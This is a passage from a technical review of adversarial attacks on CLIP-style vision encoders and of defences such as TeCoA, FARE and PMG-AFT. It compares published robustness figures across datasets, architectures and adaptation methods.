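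The CLIP result is the most relevant and the hardest to interpret. Eight of the eleven attacks that Ban and Dong compared produce exactly the same error rate on CIFAR-100, 80.41%, and all eleven produce error rates between 98% and 99.1% on a dataset of bird species. Without the error rates before the attack, we can't tell whether the attacks were that effective or some of the fine-tuned CLIP models were already poor.

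The SimCLR and MAE encoders provide better evidence that a reused attack can still work after full fine-tuning. As a control, Ban and Dong added 0.05 to every pixel value. The average error stayed between 12.5% and 13.8%, so brightening the image by the full budget isn't enough to raise it much. Results under attack varied a lot between tasks. For ResNet-101, the error was 94% on car models but 11% on house numbers. Ban and Dong also saved each perturbation at four points during its optimization and reported the best result. An attacker who can't test the deployed model wouldn't know which of the four to use.

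The best attack before fine-tuning was not the best one afterwards. On ResNet-101 with an ImageNet head, a standard universal perturbation crafted through the head caused 88% error on ImageNet, compared with 37% for the basic first-layer attack. On the fine-tuned copies, the head attack averaged 44% error and the first-layer attack 67%. These figures come from different datasets, but the reversal fits the idea that fine-tuning disturbs the late features that a head attack exploits and leaves the early ones mostly intact.

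Longer fine-tuning didn't necessarily help either. In one test on STL-10, a model had 95.4% clean accuracy after five passes through the training data and 55.0% accuracy under the first-layer attack. By the nineteenth pass, clean accuracy had risen to 97.0%, but accuracy under the same reused perturbation had fallen to 29.0%.

Pulfer's results seem to conflict with these, since full fine-tuning stopped most of the attacks Pulfer tested. But Ban and Dong allowed a larger perturbation and attacked an earlier layer. Pulfer's models were also fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, which may have changed the weights more than training on smaller datasets did. No experiment varies these factors one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

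In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) presented AdvEncoder, which trains a network to generate one universal perturbation. They found that an embedding might move a long way and still stay within the region of its original class, and that fine-tuning could shift the boundaries so that an image that had left its class was classified correctly again. AdvEncoder therefore pushes embeddings away from the originals and also changes the images' fine texture. The attacked images cluster together, far from all the normal ones.

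With a budget of 10/255, AdvEncoder's average success rate against ImageNet-pretrained encoders ranged from 67% to 83% across 14 training methods. The encoders were all ResNet-18s, and none was CLIP. For one of them, MoCo v2+, the success rate on CIFAR-10 was 82% before full fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues plot the results after fine-tuning and describe the attack's performance as still excellent.

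### Secret weights and robust weights

When an attack made on one classifier fails on another, it shows only that the attacker had the wrong gradients. AutoAttack defeated Yu and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP encoder almost completely by using that encoder's own weights. An encoder from another full fine-tuning run might have resisted perturbations made on the original CLIP, but anyone who obtained its weights could attack it directly. *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness* (2021) found that fine-tuned ImageNet models were less robust to direct attack than models trained from scratch on the target task.

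Mei and colleagues tested reused and direct attacks on the same models. They replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B with TeCoA or FARE, two versions of ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on adversarial images with a training budget of 4/255. They then attacked each system at 8/255 with perturbations made on the original CLIP encoder, TeCoA and FARE. The table shows captioning scores.

| Encoder in LLaVA | No attack | Made on original CLIP | Made on TeCoA | Made on FARE |
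|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 22.1 | 38.7 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 92.2 | 25.3 | 54.5 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 25.1 | 48.6 |

Perturbations made on the original CLIP had almost no effect on the two copies, TeCoA and FARE. (TeCoA's score rose slightly, but the attacked scores come from 500 images and the clean scores from the full dataset.) When Mei and colleagues made the perturbations on the copy they were attacking, the score fell by 71% for TeCoA and 53% for FARE. The copies are still more robust than the original CLIP, whose score fell by 97% under the same kind of attack. But testing them only with perturbations made on the original would make them seem almost immune.

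Even the attack made with FARE's own weights underestimates how vulnerable FARE is. Perturbations made on TeCoA reduced FARE's score to 25.1, about half its score under perturbations made with its own weights. One possible reason is that FARE's training limits how far an attack can move the image embedding, so its gradients may be a poor guide for embedding attacks. An attacker without FARE's weights could therefore do more damage by making perturbations on another fine-tuned copy of CLIP than by stealing FARE's weights and running the same embedding attack on them.

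## Fine-tuning the encoder on adversarial images

TeCoA and FARE, the two more robust encoders in Mei and colleagues' tests, are robust because of adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the encoder to be less sensitive to pixel changes. This fine-tuning produces useful robust accuracy at 2/255 and even 4/255, but it also lowers clean accuracy by an amount that depends heavily on the loss function.

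### The min-max objective

With V for the encoder's weights and k for the correct class of image x, adversarial fine-tuning solves

min over V of the average over (x, k) of [ max over z of L(g(z, V), k) ]

where z is any valid image within the budget ε of x. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a deep network, so the training program approximates it:

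1. Take a batch of training images and hold the weights fixed.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each image to raise the loss.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and change the weights slightly to lower it.
4. Discard the perturbed images and start again with a new batch, because the old perturbations fit the old weights.

The first-order formula for an attack explains why this helps. With two classes, a clean margin m and a difference d between the class vectors, the loss under the worst perturbation is roughly

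log( 1 + exp( −(m − ε · ‖J(x)ᵀd‖₁) ) )

Ordinary training lowers its loss only by raising the margin m. Adversarial training can also lower its loss by shrinking ‖J(x)ᵀd‖₁, which makes the margin less sensitive to pixel changes. In the earlier example with one stable and one fragile feature, the head that used both equally had the lower loss under ordinary training. Under attack, the head that uses only the stable feature has the lower loss, 0.47 compared with 1.70. Adversarial fine-tuning can also reduce the encoder's response to the fragile feature.

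Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a ten-step attack takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps but trained for only two passes over ImageNet, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP from scratch. Sibo Wang and colleagues needed 234 seconds per pass over Tiny-ImageNet for ordinary fine-tuning and 551 seconds for TeCoA. They mention both two-step and ten-step attacks during training, but appear to have used two steps, based on these timings. A weak training attack is risky because it underestimates the maximum loss, and the encoder may learn to resist that attack without becoming robust.

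### A new head lets the encoder forget the text

The traditional version of adversarial training uses one-hot labels (1 for the correct class and 0 for all the others) and a new head that learns along with the encoder. This can make the encoder robust on the training classes, but nothing in the loss keeps its embeddings compatible with CLIP's text encoder. Suppose training rotated every image embedding and every class vector by the same rotation R. All the scores would stay the same, because

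(R g(x))ᵀ(R wⱼ) = g(x)ᵀwⱼ

and so would the loss. The text embeddings don't rotate, however, so a text-prompt head would now compare images with the wrong directions. Training has no reason to choose a rotation like this, but it has no reason to avoid one either. *Navigating the Trade-off*, a survey of defences for CLIP-like models, makes the same point in general terms: *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025) attributes the loss of zero-shot ability under standard adversarial training to broken alignment between images and text.

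### TeCoA

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, avoided this problem by keeping the text embeddings as the head. Their method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), uses the loss

L_TeCoA(z, k) = −log [ exp(c · cos(g(z), tₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(c · cos(g(z), tⱼ)) ]

where tⱼ is the text embedding of the prompt for class j and c is CLIP's temperature factor. The loss falls when the adversarial image's embedding moves towards the right class text and away from the others. Despite the word "contrastive", this is the cross-entropy loss of the text-prompt classifier, with the head frozen and the encoder in training. (Later papers print the formula without c. Taken literally, that version could never give any of 1,000 classes a probability above 0.7%, so the code presumably includes the factor.)

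Freezing the head prevents the rotation, but it protects only the directions that the training classes use. The 200 class texts of Tiny-ImageNet use at most 199 of the 512 directions in ViT-B/32's embedding, and the others may matter a great deal for telling apart car models or flowers. Another problem, raised by Schlarmann and colleagues, is that TeCoA can change the embedding's length arbitrarily, because cosine similarity ignores it. This doesn't affect text-prompt classification, but it can affect chat systems such as LLaVA, which use the unnormalized vectors.

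Mao and colleagues tested the loss with both fine-tuning and visual prompt tuning, which freezes the encoder and learns extra inputs for it, such as a pattern added to the pixels of every image. Visual prompt tuning worked better than fine-tuning without text guidance, but fine-tuning worked better when text guidance was added. This fits the rotation argument, because a prompt has few parameters with which to distort the embedding, while fine-tuning can distort it a lot unless the text constrains it.

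Sibo Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with text guidance on ViT-B/32, training on Tiny-ImageNet and attacking with PGD at 1/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, fine-tuning and visual prompts had almost the same robust accuracy, at 19.3% and 18.6%. Although visual prompts learn fewer parameters, they preserved less of CLIP's general abilities. Their robust accuracy on the other 15 datasets averaged 18.3%, compared with 27.5% for fine-tuning. Average clean accuracy over all 16 datasets fell from 60.0% for the original CLIP to 47.0% with fine-tuning and 28.5% with visual prompts.

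### FARE

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) uses neither labels nor text. Schlarmann and colleagues keep a frozen copy g₀ of the original encoder and minimize

L_FARE(x) = max over z of ‖g(z) − g₀(x)‖₂²

The attacker tries to move the embedding as far as possible from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance. Since z can be the clean image itself, the loss also keeps the clean image's embedding close to the original one.

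This makes FARE useful for heads that were not used in its training. If the loss for an image x is δ² after training, every perturbed version of x has an embedding within δ of g₀(x). Any linear head whose nearest decision boundary is more than δ from g₀(x) then gives all those versions the label it gave g₀(x). This follows from the argument behind Nern and colleagues' theorem. The head can come from text prompts or from a probe trained on the old features. In practice δ is uncertain, because PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and the loss may be much larger on images unlike the training set. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that if a clean image's new embedding is within δ of the old one, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2δ divided by the old embedding's length.

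The team tested the fine-tuned encoders in LLaVA-1.5-7B by replacing its original ViT-L/14 without changing the language model, which had been tuned to the original encoder. The average score over four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder, 71.1 with FARE and 61.6 with TeCoA, both trained at 2/255. Under attack at 2/255, the averages were 2.3 with the original encoder, 33.2 with FARE and 28.3 with TeCoA.

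To be this general, FARE has to resist movement in every direction of the embedding, including directions that a given classifier ignores, while TeCoA can concentrate on the differences between class texts. Each method trains the encoder against its own kind of attack, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen, 2025) compares the two kinds on 10,000 ImageNet images. A TeCoA-style attack lowered the average similarity between an image and its class label from 0.285 to 0.120, while a FARE-style attack lowered it only to 0.170. The FARE-style attack moved the image embedding further from the original, to a cosine similarity of 0.271 compared with 0.597 for the TeCoA-style attack, and further from a written description of the picture.

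### Guidance from the original model

PMG-AFT (Pre-trained Model Guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), by Sibo Wang and colleagues, keeps TeCoA's loss and adds two terms to limit overfitting to the training classes. Let P(z) be the class probabilities from the encoder in training and P₀(z) those from the original CLIP. The full loss is

L = L_TeCoA(z, k) + α · KL(P(z) ‖ P₀(z)) + β · KL(P(z) ‖ P(x))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match. The α term penalizes the difference between the new model's output on an adversarial image and the original model's output on the same image. The β term penalizes the difference between the new model's outputs on the adversarial image and the clean one. The team set both α and β to 1.

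The α term seems self-defeating at first because the two encoders are identical when training starts. An image that fools one also fools the other, so the term pulls the fine-tuned model toward the original model's wrong answer. This may also happen later in training, since Mei and colleagues found that perturbations made on TeCoA still greatly reduced the original CLIP's accuracy. FARE avoids the problem by taking its reference from the clean image.

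Sibo Wang and colleagues added the terms to TeCoA one at a time. The α term raised average clean accuracy from 47.0% to 58.3% but robust accuracy only from 27.0% to 28.4%. The β term then raised robust accuracy to 32.0% and lowered clean accuracy to 55.7%. Guidance from the original model (α) therefore mainly recovers clean accuracy, while training the new model to give consistent answers (β) adds most of the extra robustness. When they matched features by L₂ distance instead of matching class probabilities, robust accuracy fell to 22.9%. FARE uses the same kind of distance successfully, but it matches clean embeddings and has no competing classification loss.

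TGA-ZSR, from Yu and colleagues, also builds on TeCoA's loss. It adds terms that act on attention maps, which mark the parts of an image that respond to the class text. *AGFT* (2026) describes one module that refines the attention and another that uses it to constrain the model. The aim is to keep an attack from shifting the model's attention to irrelevant parts of the image.

### Three methods on 16 datasets

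In *Diversifying Counterattacks*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE as baselines for a defence that alters images at test time. All three versions used ViT-B/32 and were trained on Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows their average accuracy in percent on 16 other datasets under ten-step PGD.

| Encoder | Training budget | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
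| Original CLIP | None | 61.51 | 2.73 | 0.06 |
| TeCoA | 1/255 | 40.23 | 26.54 | 6.48 |
| PMG-AFT | 1/255 | 42.26 | 28.77 | 7.05 |
| FARE | 1/255 | 50.96 | 20.03 | 1.53 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 35.57 | Not given | 10.15 |
| PMG-AFT | 4/255 | 37.58 | Not given | 10.95 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 46.23 | Not given | 3.78 |

At 1/255, the attack success rate calculated from these averages was 95.6% for the original CLIP, 60.7% for FARE, 34.0% for TeCoA and 31.9% for PMG-AFT. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, all three methods raised robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy, so the gain can't come from classifying more clean images correctly.

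FARE kept the most clean accuracy but gained the least robustness. Training at 4/255 instead of 1/255 lowered each method's clean accuracy by about 5 points and raised its accuracy under the stronger attack by 2 to 4 points. Even then, no method kept more than 11% accuracy under attack at 4/255.

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On the everyday objects in STL-10, TeCoA trained at 1/255 scored 87.4% on clean images and 70.1% under attack at 1/255. On Food101, its clean accuracy was 30.0%, compared with 83.9% for the original CLIP, and its robust accuracy was 13.9%. On pictures of aircraft models, its clean accuracy was only 5.4%. Tiny-ImageNet's classes are much closer to STL-10's than to the specific foods and aircraft models in the other two datasets. The 16 datasets also include ImageNet, which isn't completely new to the encoders because it contains all of Tiny-ImageNet's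 classes.

Robust accuracy also depends on the training data. When Sibo Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 instead of Tiny-ImageNet, PMG-AFT's average robust accuracy at 1/255 fell from 32.0% to 26.1%, and TeCoA's fell from 27.0% to about 21.4%.

### Larger models, larger budgets and stronger attacks

*Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2023) made an early criticism of TeCoA, that its developers had shown it to work only against extremely small perturbations. The best answer comes from Schlarmann and colleagues, who trained TeCoA and FARE on ImageNet with CLIP's ViT-L/14 and tested them at 2/255 and 4/255. They used two 100-step attacks from AutoAttack, one based on cross-entropy and the other on the targeted DLR loss. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "other datasets" is an average over 13.

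| ViT-L/14 encoder | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: 2/255 | ImageNet: 4/255 | Other datasets: clean | Other datasets: 2/255 | Other datasets: 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
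| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

Fine-tuning on adversarial images made the encoder more robust. With TeCoA trained at 4/255, about 59% of the correctly classified ImageNet images were still classified correctly under an attack at 4/255. Fine-tuning therefore probably raised the median smallest successful perturbation from below 2/255 to above 4/255.

TeCoA did better on ImageNet, where it had labels. Its clean accuracy there rose from 74.9% to 80.2% with the smaller training budget, because adversarial fine-tuning also teaches the task. On the other datasets, the two methods had similar robust accuracy when trained at 4/255, but FARE was about 7 points more accurate on clean images. At 4/255, attacks on correct answers in those datasets succeeded less often against TeCoA (about 41%) than against FARE (about 47%).

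FARE performed much better here than in Jiang's comparison, where its robust accuracy at 4/255 was less than half of TeCoA's. The reason is unclear because the two studies differ in architecture, training data and attack. The training images are a plausible cause, since FARE learns only from them, and ImageNet has far more images than Tiny-ImageNet, at higher resolution.

Robustness also depends on the architecture. When Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE on ImageNet at 4/255 and tested it at the same budget, its ImageNet accuracy was 14.8% on ViT-B/32 and 33.3% on ViT-L/14. On ViT-B/32, a learning rate ten times as high raised this accuracy from 14.8% to 20.2% but cut clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. They chose the lower rate to protect accuracy on the other datasets, so part of FARE's advantage in clean accuracy comes from its training settings rather than its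 loss.

### Which abilities the encoder loses

Adversarial fine-tuning reduces clean accuracy mostly on tasks that differ from the training set. For ViT-L/14 trained at 2/255, accuracy on photographs of car models fell from 77.9% to 50.1% with TeCoA but only to 70.5% with FARE. On flower species, it fell from 79.2% to 51.8% with TeCoA and 70.6% with FARE. On STL-10, where the original encoder scored 99.3%, neither method reduced accuracy by more than about 3 points.

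On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, FARE did no better than TeCoA. The original CLIP scored 62.6%, TeCoA 26.1% and FARE 25.4%. A likely reason is that FARE trains on ImageNet, which contains few pictures that resemble satellite images. Unlike TeCoA, FARE doesn't depend on class names, but its loss only preserves the embeddings of images like those it trains on.

Sibo Wang and colleagues also found that adversarial fine-tuning on Tiny-ImageNet moved the weights further from the original CLIP than ordinary fine-tuning did. Averaging the new and old weights can recover clean accuracy, but PMG-AFT gave a better trade-off in their tests.

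In the team's ViT-B/32 results, TeCoA's average accuracy fell from 27.0% under PGD to 10.3% under full AutoAttack at 1/255, and PMG-AFT's fell from 32.0% to 17.9%. Both methods still helped, since the original CLIP kept only 1.7% under AutoAttack. The two fine-tuned encoders lost only one or two points on Tiny-ImageNet. Almost all of the drop came from datasets they had not trained on, such as STL-10, where TeCoA's accuracy fell from 70.7% to 23.2%. As with the original CLIP, the team's PGD results for unseen datasets are poor evidence of robustness.

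### Close comparisons can depend on one dataset

Waseda and colleagues ran AutoAttack at 4/255 on models trained on ImageNet. (The architecture is probably ViT-B/32, since FARE's clean ImageNet accuracy was 50.6%, close to the 51.1% in Schlarmann's ViT-B/32 tests.) Average accuracy under attack on 16 other datasets was 23.6% for PMG-AFT, 21.8% for TeCoA and 10.3% for TGA-ZSR. TGA-ZSR had the highest clean accuracy, 51.1%, compared with about 43% for the other two. Some of its results are strange, such as 0.2% clean accuracy on EuroSAT, where guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

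PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA comes almost entirely from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. PMG-AFT scored 48.0% on clean PCAM images and 47.7% under attack, close to the score of about 50% from giving every image the same answer, with or without an attack. TeCoA scored 57.9% on clean images and 20.5% under attack. Without PCAM, the averages under attack are 21.9% for PMG-AFT and 21.8% for TeCoA.

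The same thing happens in Schlarmann's results at 4/255. FARE trained at 4/255 scored 50.0% on clean PCAM images and 50.2% under attack, while TeCoA fell from 50.0% to 44.0%. Leaving PCAM out reduces FARE's lead on the unseen datasets from 0.5 points to less than 0.1, but FARE still leads by 3.7 points at 2/255. PMG-AFT also still leads TeCoA without PCAM in Jiang's test at 1/255, by 27.6% to 25.1%.

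### Newer methods and better-tuned baselines

TeCoA improves with different training settings. The original ViT-B/32 checkpoint was trained for ten passes over the data with a two-step attack at 1/255. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained the same architecture with the settings they had chosen for FARE, which use fewer passes and a ten-step attack, and it outperformed the original checkpoint. A new method that outperforms the original checkpoint may therefore owe its advantage to better training settings rather than a better loss.

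Recent methods mostly try to guide the encoder with more than class names. QT-AFT, from Waseda and colleagues, uses detailed captions that another model writes for the ImageNet training images. Its attack pushes each image away from both its original embedding and its caption, so the encoder learns to preserve information beyond the object's class. In the team's tests, QT-AFT had the highest robust accuracy on 12 of 16 unseen datasets under AutoAttack at 4/255. Its average clean accuracy was 51.6%, slightly above FARE's 50.3%.

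According to *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026), AdvFLYP applies adversarial training with a contrastive loss to image-text pairs from the web, the kind of data CLIP was originally trained on. It also matches the original model's features and predictions, which combines the ideas behind FARE and PMG-AFT. Web captions cover far more subjects than ImageNet's labels, so this approach could reduce the damage to tasks such as recognizing satellite images.

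The same October 2026 paper introduces TRAG, which limits how far image embeddings may drift during training. It derives a separate constraint for each image from the local responses of CLIP's original text encoder. But FARE penalizes a given distance equally in every direction and for every image, whether or not the movement would change which text the image matches.

A fair comparison requires tuning the older methods as carefully as the new ones. *AGFT*, another method from 2026, trains on ImageNet and adjusts PMG-AFT's learning rate because the original settings came from a smaller dataset. But it runs TeCoA with the official settings, even though Schlarmann and colleagues had already found better ones.

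## Adapting an already robust encoder to a new task

A developer who starts from a robust encoder such as TeCoA or FARE usually still has to adapt it to a particular task by changing only the head, training a few extra parameters or fine-tuning the whole model. Unlike with a standard encoder, adaptation can reduce the robustness the encoder already has.

Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) compared these choices most fully in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, though mainly on adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers rather than CLIP. They used ViT-B/16 and Swin-B (a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image), both pretrained at a budget of 4/255. They gave each encoder a new head with random weights and tuned the resulting model in six ways: full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA, bias terms only, visual prompt tuning (here, ten learned vectors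 added to the input of every layer) and a linear probe. For the adversarial versions of these methods, they trained on seven-step PGD at 8/255. They tested with ten-step PGD at the same budget.

The table shows the results for the robust ViT-B/16. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Caltech256, clean training | Caltech256, adversarial training |
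|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.6 / 9.6 | 89.3 / 51.6 | 80.0 / 6.4 | 71.0 / 36.7 |
| Adapters | 97.7 / 8.2 | 88.2 / 52.6 | 85.6 / 9.7 | 78.1 / 46.5 |
| LoRA | 97.8 / 21.6 | 90.0 / 56.3 | 84.9 / 6.5 | 75.2 / 45.2 |
| Bias terms | 98.0 / 9.4 | 88.3 / 52.9 | 86.7 / 4.1 | 77.1 / 47.2 |
| Visual prompts | 97.5 / 10.2 | 88.6 / 54.3 | 85.3 / 9.0 | 75.5 / 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 / 19.9 | 84.4 / 35.8 | 82.9 / 32.7 | 79.4 / 48.2 |

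### Clean training removes most of the robustness

After clean training on Caltech256, the linear probe had 32.7% robust accuracy, while no other method had more than 9.7%. Clean accuracy was similar for all six methods, so the probe's higher robust accuracy reflects a lower attack success rate (about 61%, compared with at least 88% for the others). On Swin-B the gap was wider, with 47.1% robust accuracy for the probe and 0.2% after full fine-tuning.

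Training fewer parameters didn't preserve the encoder's robustness. Tuning only the bias terms left 4.1% robust accuracy on Caltech256, less than full fine-tuning did. Apparently, training even a small set of parameters can change how the encoder responds to pixels, and the clean loss doesn't penalize a large response. On CIFAR-10, LoRA kept slightly more robust accuracy than the probe, but the attack success rate was about 78% for both.

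The clean-tuned models may be less robust at 8/255 than their PGD results suggest, because clean training can produce large margins that weaken PGD, and Hua and colleagues published no AutoAttack results for these models. On the other hand, 8/255 is twice the pretraining budget, so the models might keep more robustness at 4/255. The published accuracies come from the finished models, after up to 20 passes over CIFAR-10 and 40 over Caltech256, so they don't show how quickly robustness was lost or whether a developer could save some by stopping early.

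### The adversarial linear probe's surprising result

With adversarial training, the linear probe had the lowest average robust accuracy of the six methods over the two datasets, at 42.02% on ViT and 45.89% on Swin. LoRA had the highest average on ViT (50.72%), and visual prompt tuning had the highest on Swin (55.23%). But on Caltech256 alone, the probe was the most robust method on both architectures.

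Most of the linear probe's robustness came from pretraining. With Swin on Caltech256, a probe trained on clean images already had 47.1% robust accuracy, and adversarial training of the head added only 7.4 points. Full fine-tuning reached 49.1%, but almost all of that came from training on adversarial images of the new task.

The probe should therefore do well when the frozen features already suit the task. On Caltech256, a clean probe on ViT was 3.5% more accurate than clean full fine-tuning, in relative terms, and the adversarial probe was 31% more robust than adversarial full fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the clean probe was 8% less accurate and the adversarial probe 31% less robust. Hua and colleagues found a correlation of 0.896 between these two relative differences, using 51 models on five datasets. The data points aren't independent, because they paired each probe with several fine-tuned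 models. Still, a developer can use clean training, which takes less compute, to guess whether an adversarial probe is worth trying.

The probe leads less consistently under AutoAttack. On Caltech256 with Swin at 4/255, its robust accuracy was 65.7%, slightly below adapters (66.7%) and visual prompts (66.3%). On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, it had the highest robust accuracy of the six methods under PGD, at 45.5%, but fell to 30.9% under AutoAttack, below adapters at 36.3%. At 4/255 on Stanford Dogs, it still led under AutoAttack, with 73.5%.

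Hua and colleagues suggest that the frozen encoder lacks robustness at 8/255 because it was pretrained at 4/255. Stanford Dogs is an unusually easy case for an ImageNet encoder, since its pictures come from ImageNet.

### Training the head first

Every method except the probe trains a random head and parts of the encoder at the same time. The gradient that reaches the embedding is

∂L/∂g = Σ over rivals j of pⱼ (wⱼ − wₖ)

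where pⱼ is again the probability of rival j and k is the correct class. At the start, the differences wⱼ − wₖ point in arbitrary directions, and the rivals' probabilities are high because the head hasn't learned anything. The encoder therefore receives large updates that fit its features to a meaningless head, and these can damage robust features before the head becomes useful.

Hua and colleagues' fix, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), has two stages:

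1. Freeze the robust encoder and train only the head on adversarial images.
2. Keep that head and continue adversarial training with full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA or bias tuning.

New adapter and LoRA weights start at zero, so the second stage begins with the same predictions as the adversarial probe. The head's class vectors are already useful and competing classes have lower probabilities, so the encoder needs smaller changes.

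On Swin, RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy under PGD by 2.44 points, averaged over five datasets and these four tuning methods. Full fine-tuning improved the most. Its average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.3% to 57.0%, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for the other datasets. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, RoLI lowered robust accuracy under PGD by 1.5 to 4.2 points for adapters, LoRA and bias tuning.

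Full fine-tuning's largest gain was on Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy under PGD rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. But the second stage seems to have changed almost nothing there, since the final model had the same clean accuracy as the adversarial probe, 91.55%, and the same AutoAttack results at both budgets. Hua and colleagues used a very low learning rate here and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation images, so the gain may have come mainly from leaving the encoder nearly unchanged.

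Starting from a trained head can help even if it was trained only on clean images. On Caltech256, full adversarial fine-tuning reached 49.1% robust accuracy from a random head, 52.9% from a linear probe trained on clean images and 55.4% with RoLI. CLIP's text embeddings might also work as the starting head for a robust CLIP encoder, since they provide a meaningful classifier before any fine-tuning.

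### Text prompts and a linear probe on robust CLIP

Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) compared text prompts with a linear probe on the same frozen CLIP encoder in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, attacking each classifier through its own head. Their encoder, a ViT-B/32, had already been trained with TeCoA on ImageNet, so this comparison is still missing for ordinary CLIP.

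Adversarial Prompt Tuning (APT) replaces the words "a photo of a" in the prompt with learned vectors. It uses standard adversarial training but updates only the prompt, and each new attack uses the class vectors from the current prompt. All classes can share one set of learned vectors, or each class can have its own. The linear probe also trains on adversarial images.

The table shows averages over 11 datasets in percent, under 100-step PGD. The team trained the learned heads on each dataset's full training set, except on ImageNet, where it used 100 images per class. Clean accuracy differs between the two budgets even with hand-written prompts, so the team evidently used a different TeCoA encoder for each budget.

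| Head | Clean, 1/255 model | Robust at 1/255 | Attack success at 1/255 | Clean, 4/255 model | Robust at 4/255 | Attack success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompts | 45.2 | 32.1 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 10.3 | 68.8 |
| Learned prompt, shared | 70.9 | 54.3 | 23.4 | 54.9 | 24.8 | 54.8 |
| Learned prompts, one per class | 73.5 | 57.1 | 22.3 | 59.4 | 27.0 | 54.5 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 71.1 | 56.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 27.5 | 49.9 |

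With a robust encoder, the choice of head makes a real difference to robust accuracy. Higher clean accuracy explains much of the gain, but the attack success rate (calculated here from the averages) also fell by up to 19 points. The probe had the lowest attack success rate, while separate learned prompts for each class had the highest clean accuracy. Learned prompts also helped under AutoAttack at 4/255, where robust accuracy was 8.6% with hand-written prompts and 22.5% with separate learned prompts. Li and colleagues gave no AutoAttack result for the probe.

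Training the prompt on clean images raised robust accuracy over hand-written prompts but made correct answers easier to overturn on average. With 16 images per class, the adversarially trained shared prompt had 51.1% clean accuracy and 20.2% robust accuracy at 4/255. The differences that Li and colleagues list for each dataset imply averages of about 54.9% and 13.3% for the same kind of prompt trained on clean images. The attack success rate is therefore about 76% for the clean-trained prompt, 60% for the adversarially trained one and 69% for hand-written prompts. Clean training may have raised this rate partly because the newly correct images were harder ones.

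The probe needs more labels than the prompts do. With one training image per class, its robust accuracy at 4/255 was 8.5%, compared with 10.3% for hand-written prompts and 11.4% for the shared learned prompt. The probe also did worse under natural distribution shift. After training on 16 images per ImageNet class, it was the most robust head on ImageNet, at 12.9%, but its robust accuracy on sketches was only 5.1%, compared with 8.0% for a shared learned prompt.

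Rewording prompts by hand barely improves robustness. Four sensible templates had between 10.0% and 10.6% robust accuracy, and a string of random letters before the class name had 8.5%. The attacker's choice of prompt matters more. The shared learned prompt had 24.8% robust accuracy when the attack used the same prompt and at least 35% when it used any of six others. Testing a learned prompt only with attacks made for "a photo of a" would therefore overestimate its robustness.

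Prompts can overfit to the classes they are trained on. *Learning What Not to Learn* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing adversarial prompt methods quickly lost robustness on unseen classes as training went on. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) attributes overfitting to using a single prompt and found that adding more prompts helped more than lengthening one. In Li and colleagues' test, a single word learned on ImageNet slightly raised average robust accuracy on ten other datasets, possibly because one word shared by 1,000 classes has little capacity to overfit.

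### Training only the head of ordinary CLIP

Adversarially training the head has not made ordinary CLIP robust at the usual budgets. Hua and colleagues trained an adversarial linear probe on a frozen, non-robust CLIP ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, and at 8/255 its robust accuracy was 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Caltech256. Li and colleagues found that without a robust encoder, APT either failed to improve on hand-written prompts or collapsed during training. When an attack can move the embedding almost anywhere, the head has no stable features to use. A better head might still help at budgets well below 1/255, which neither team tested.

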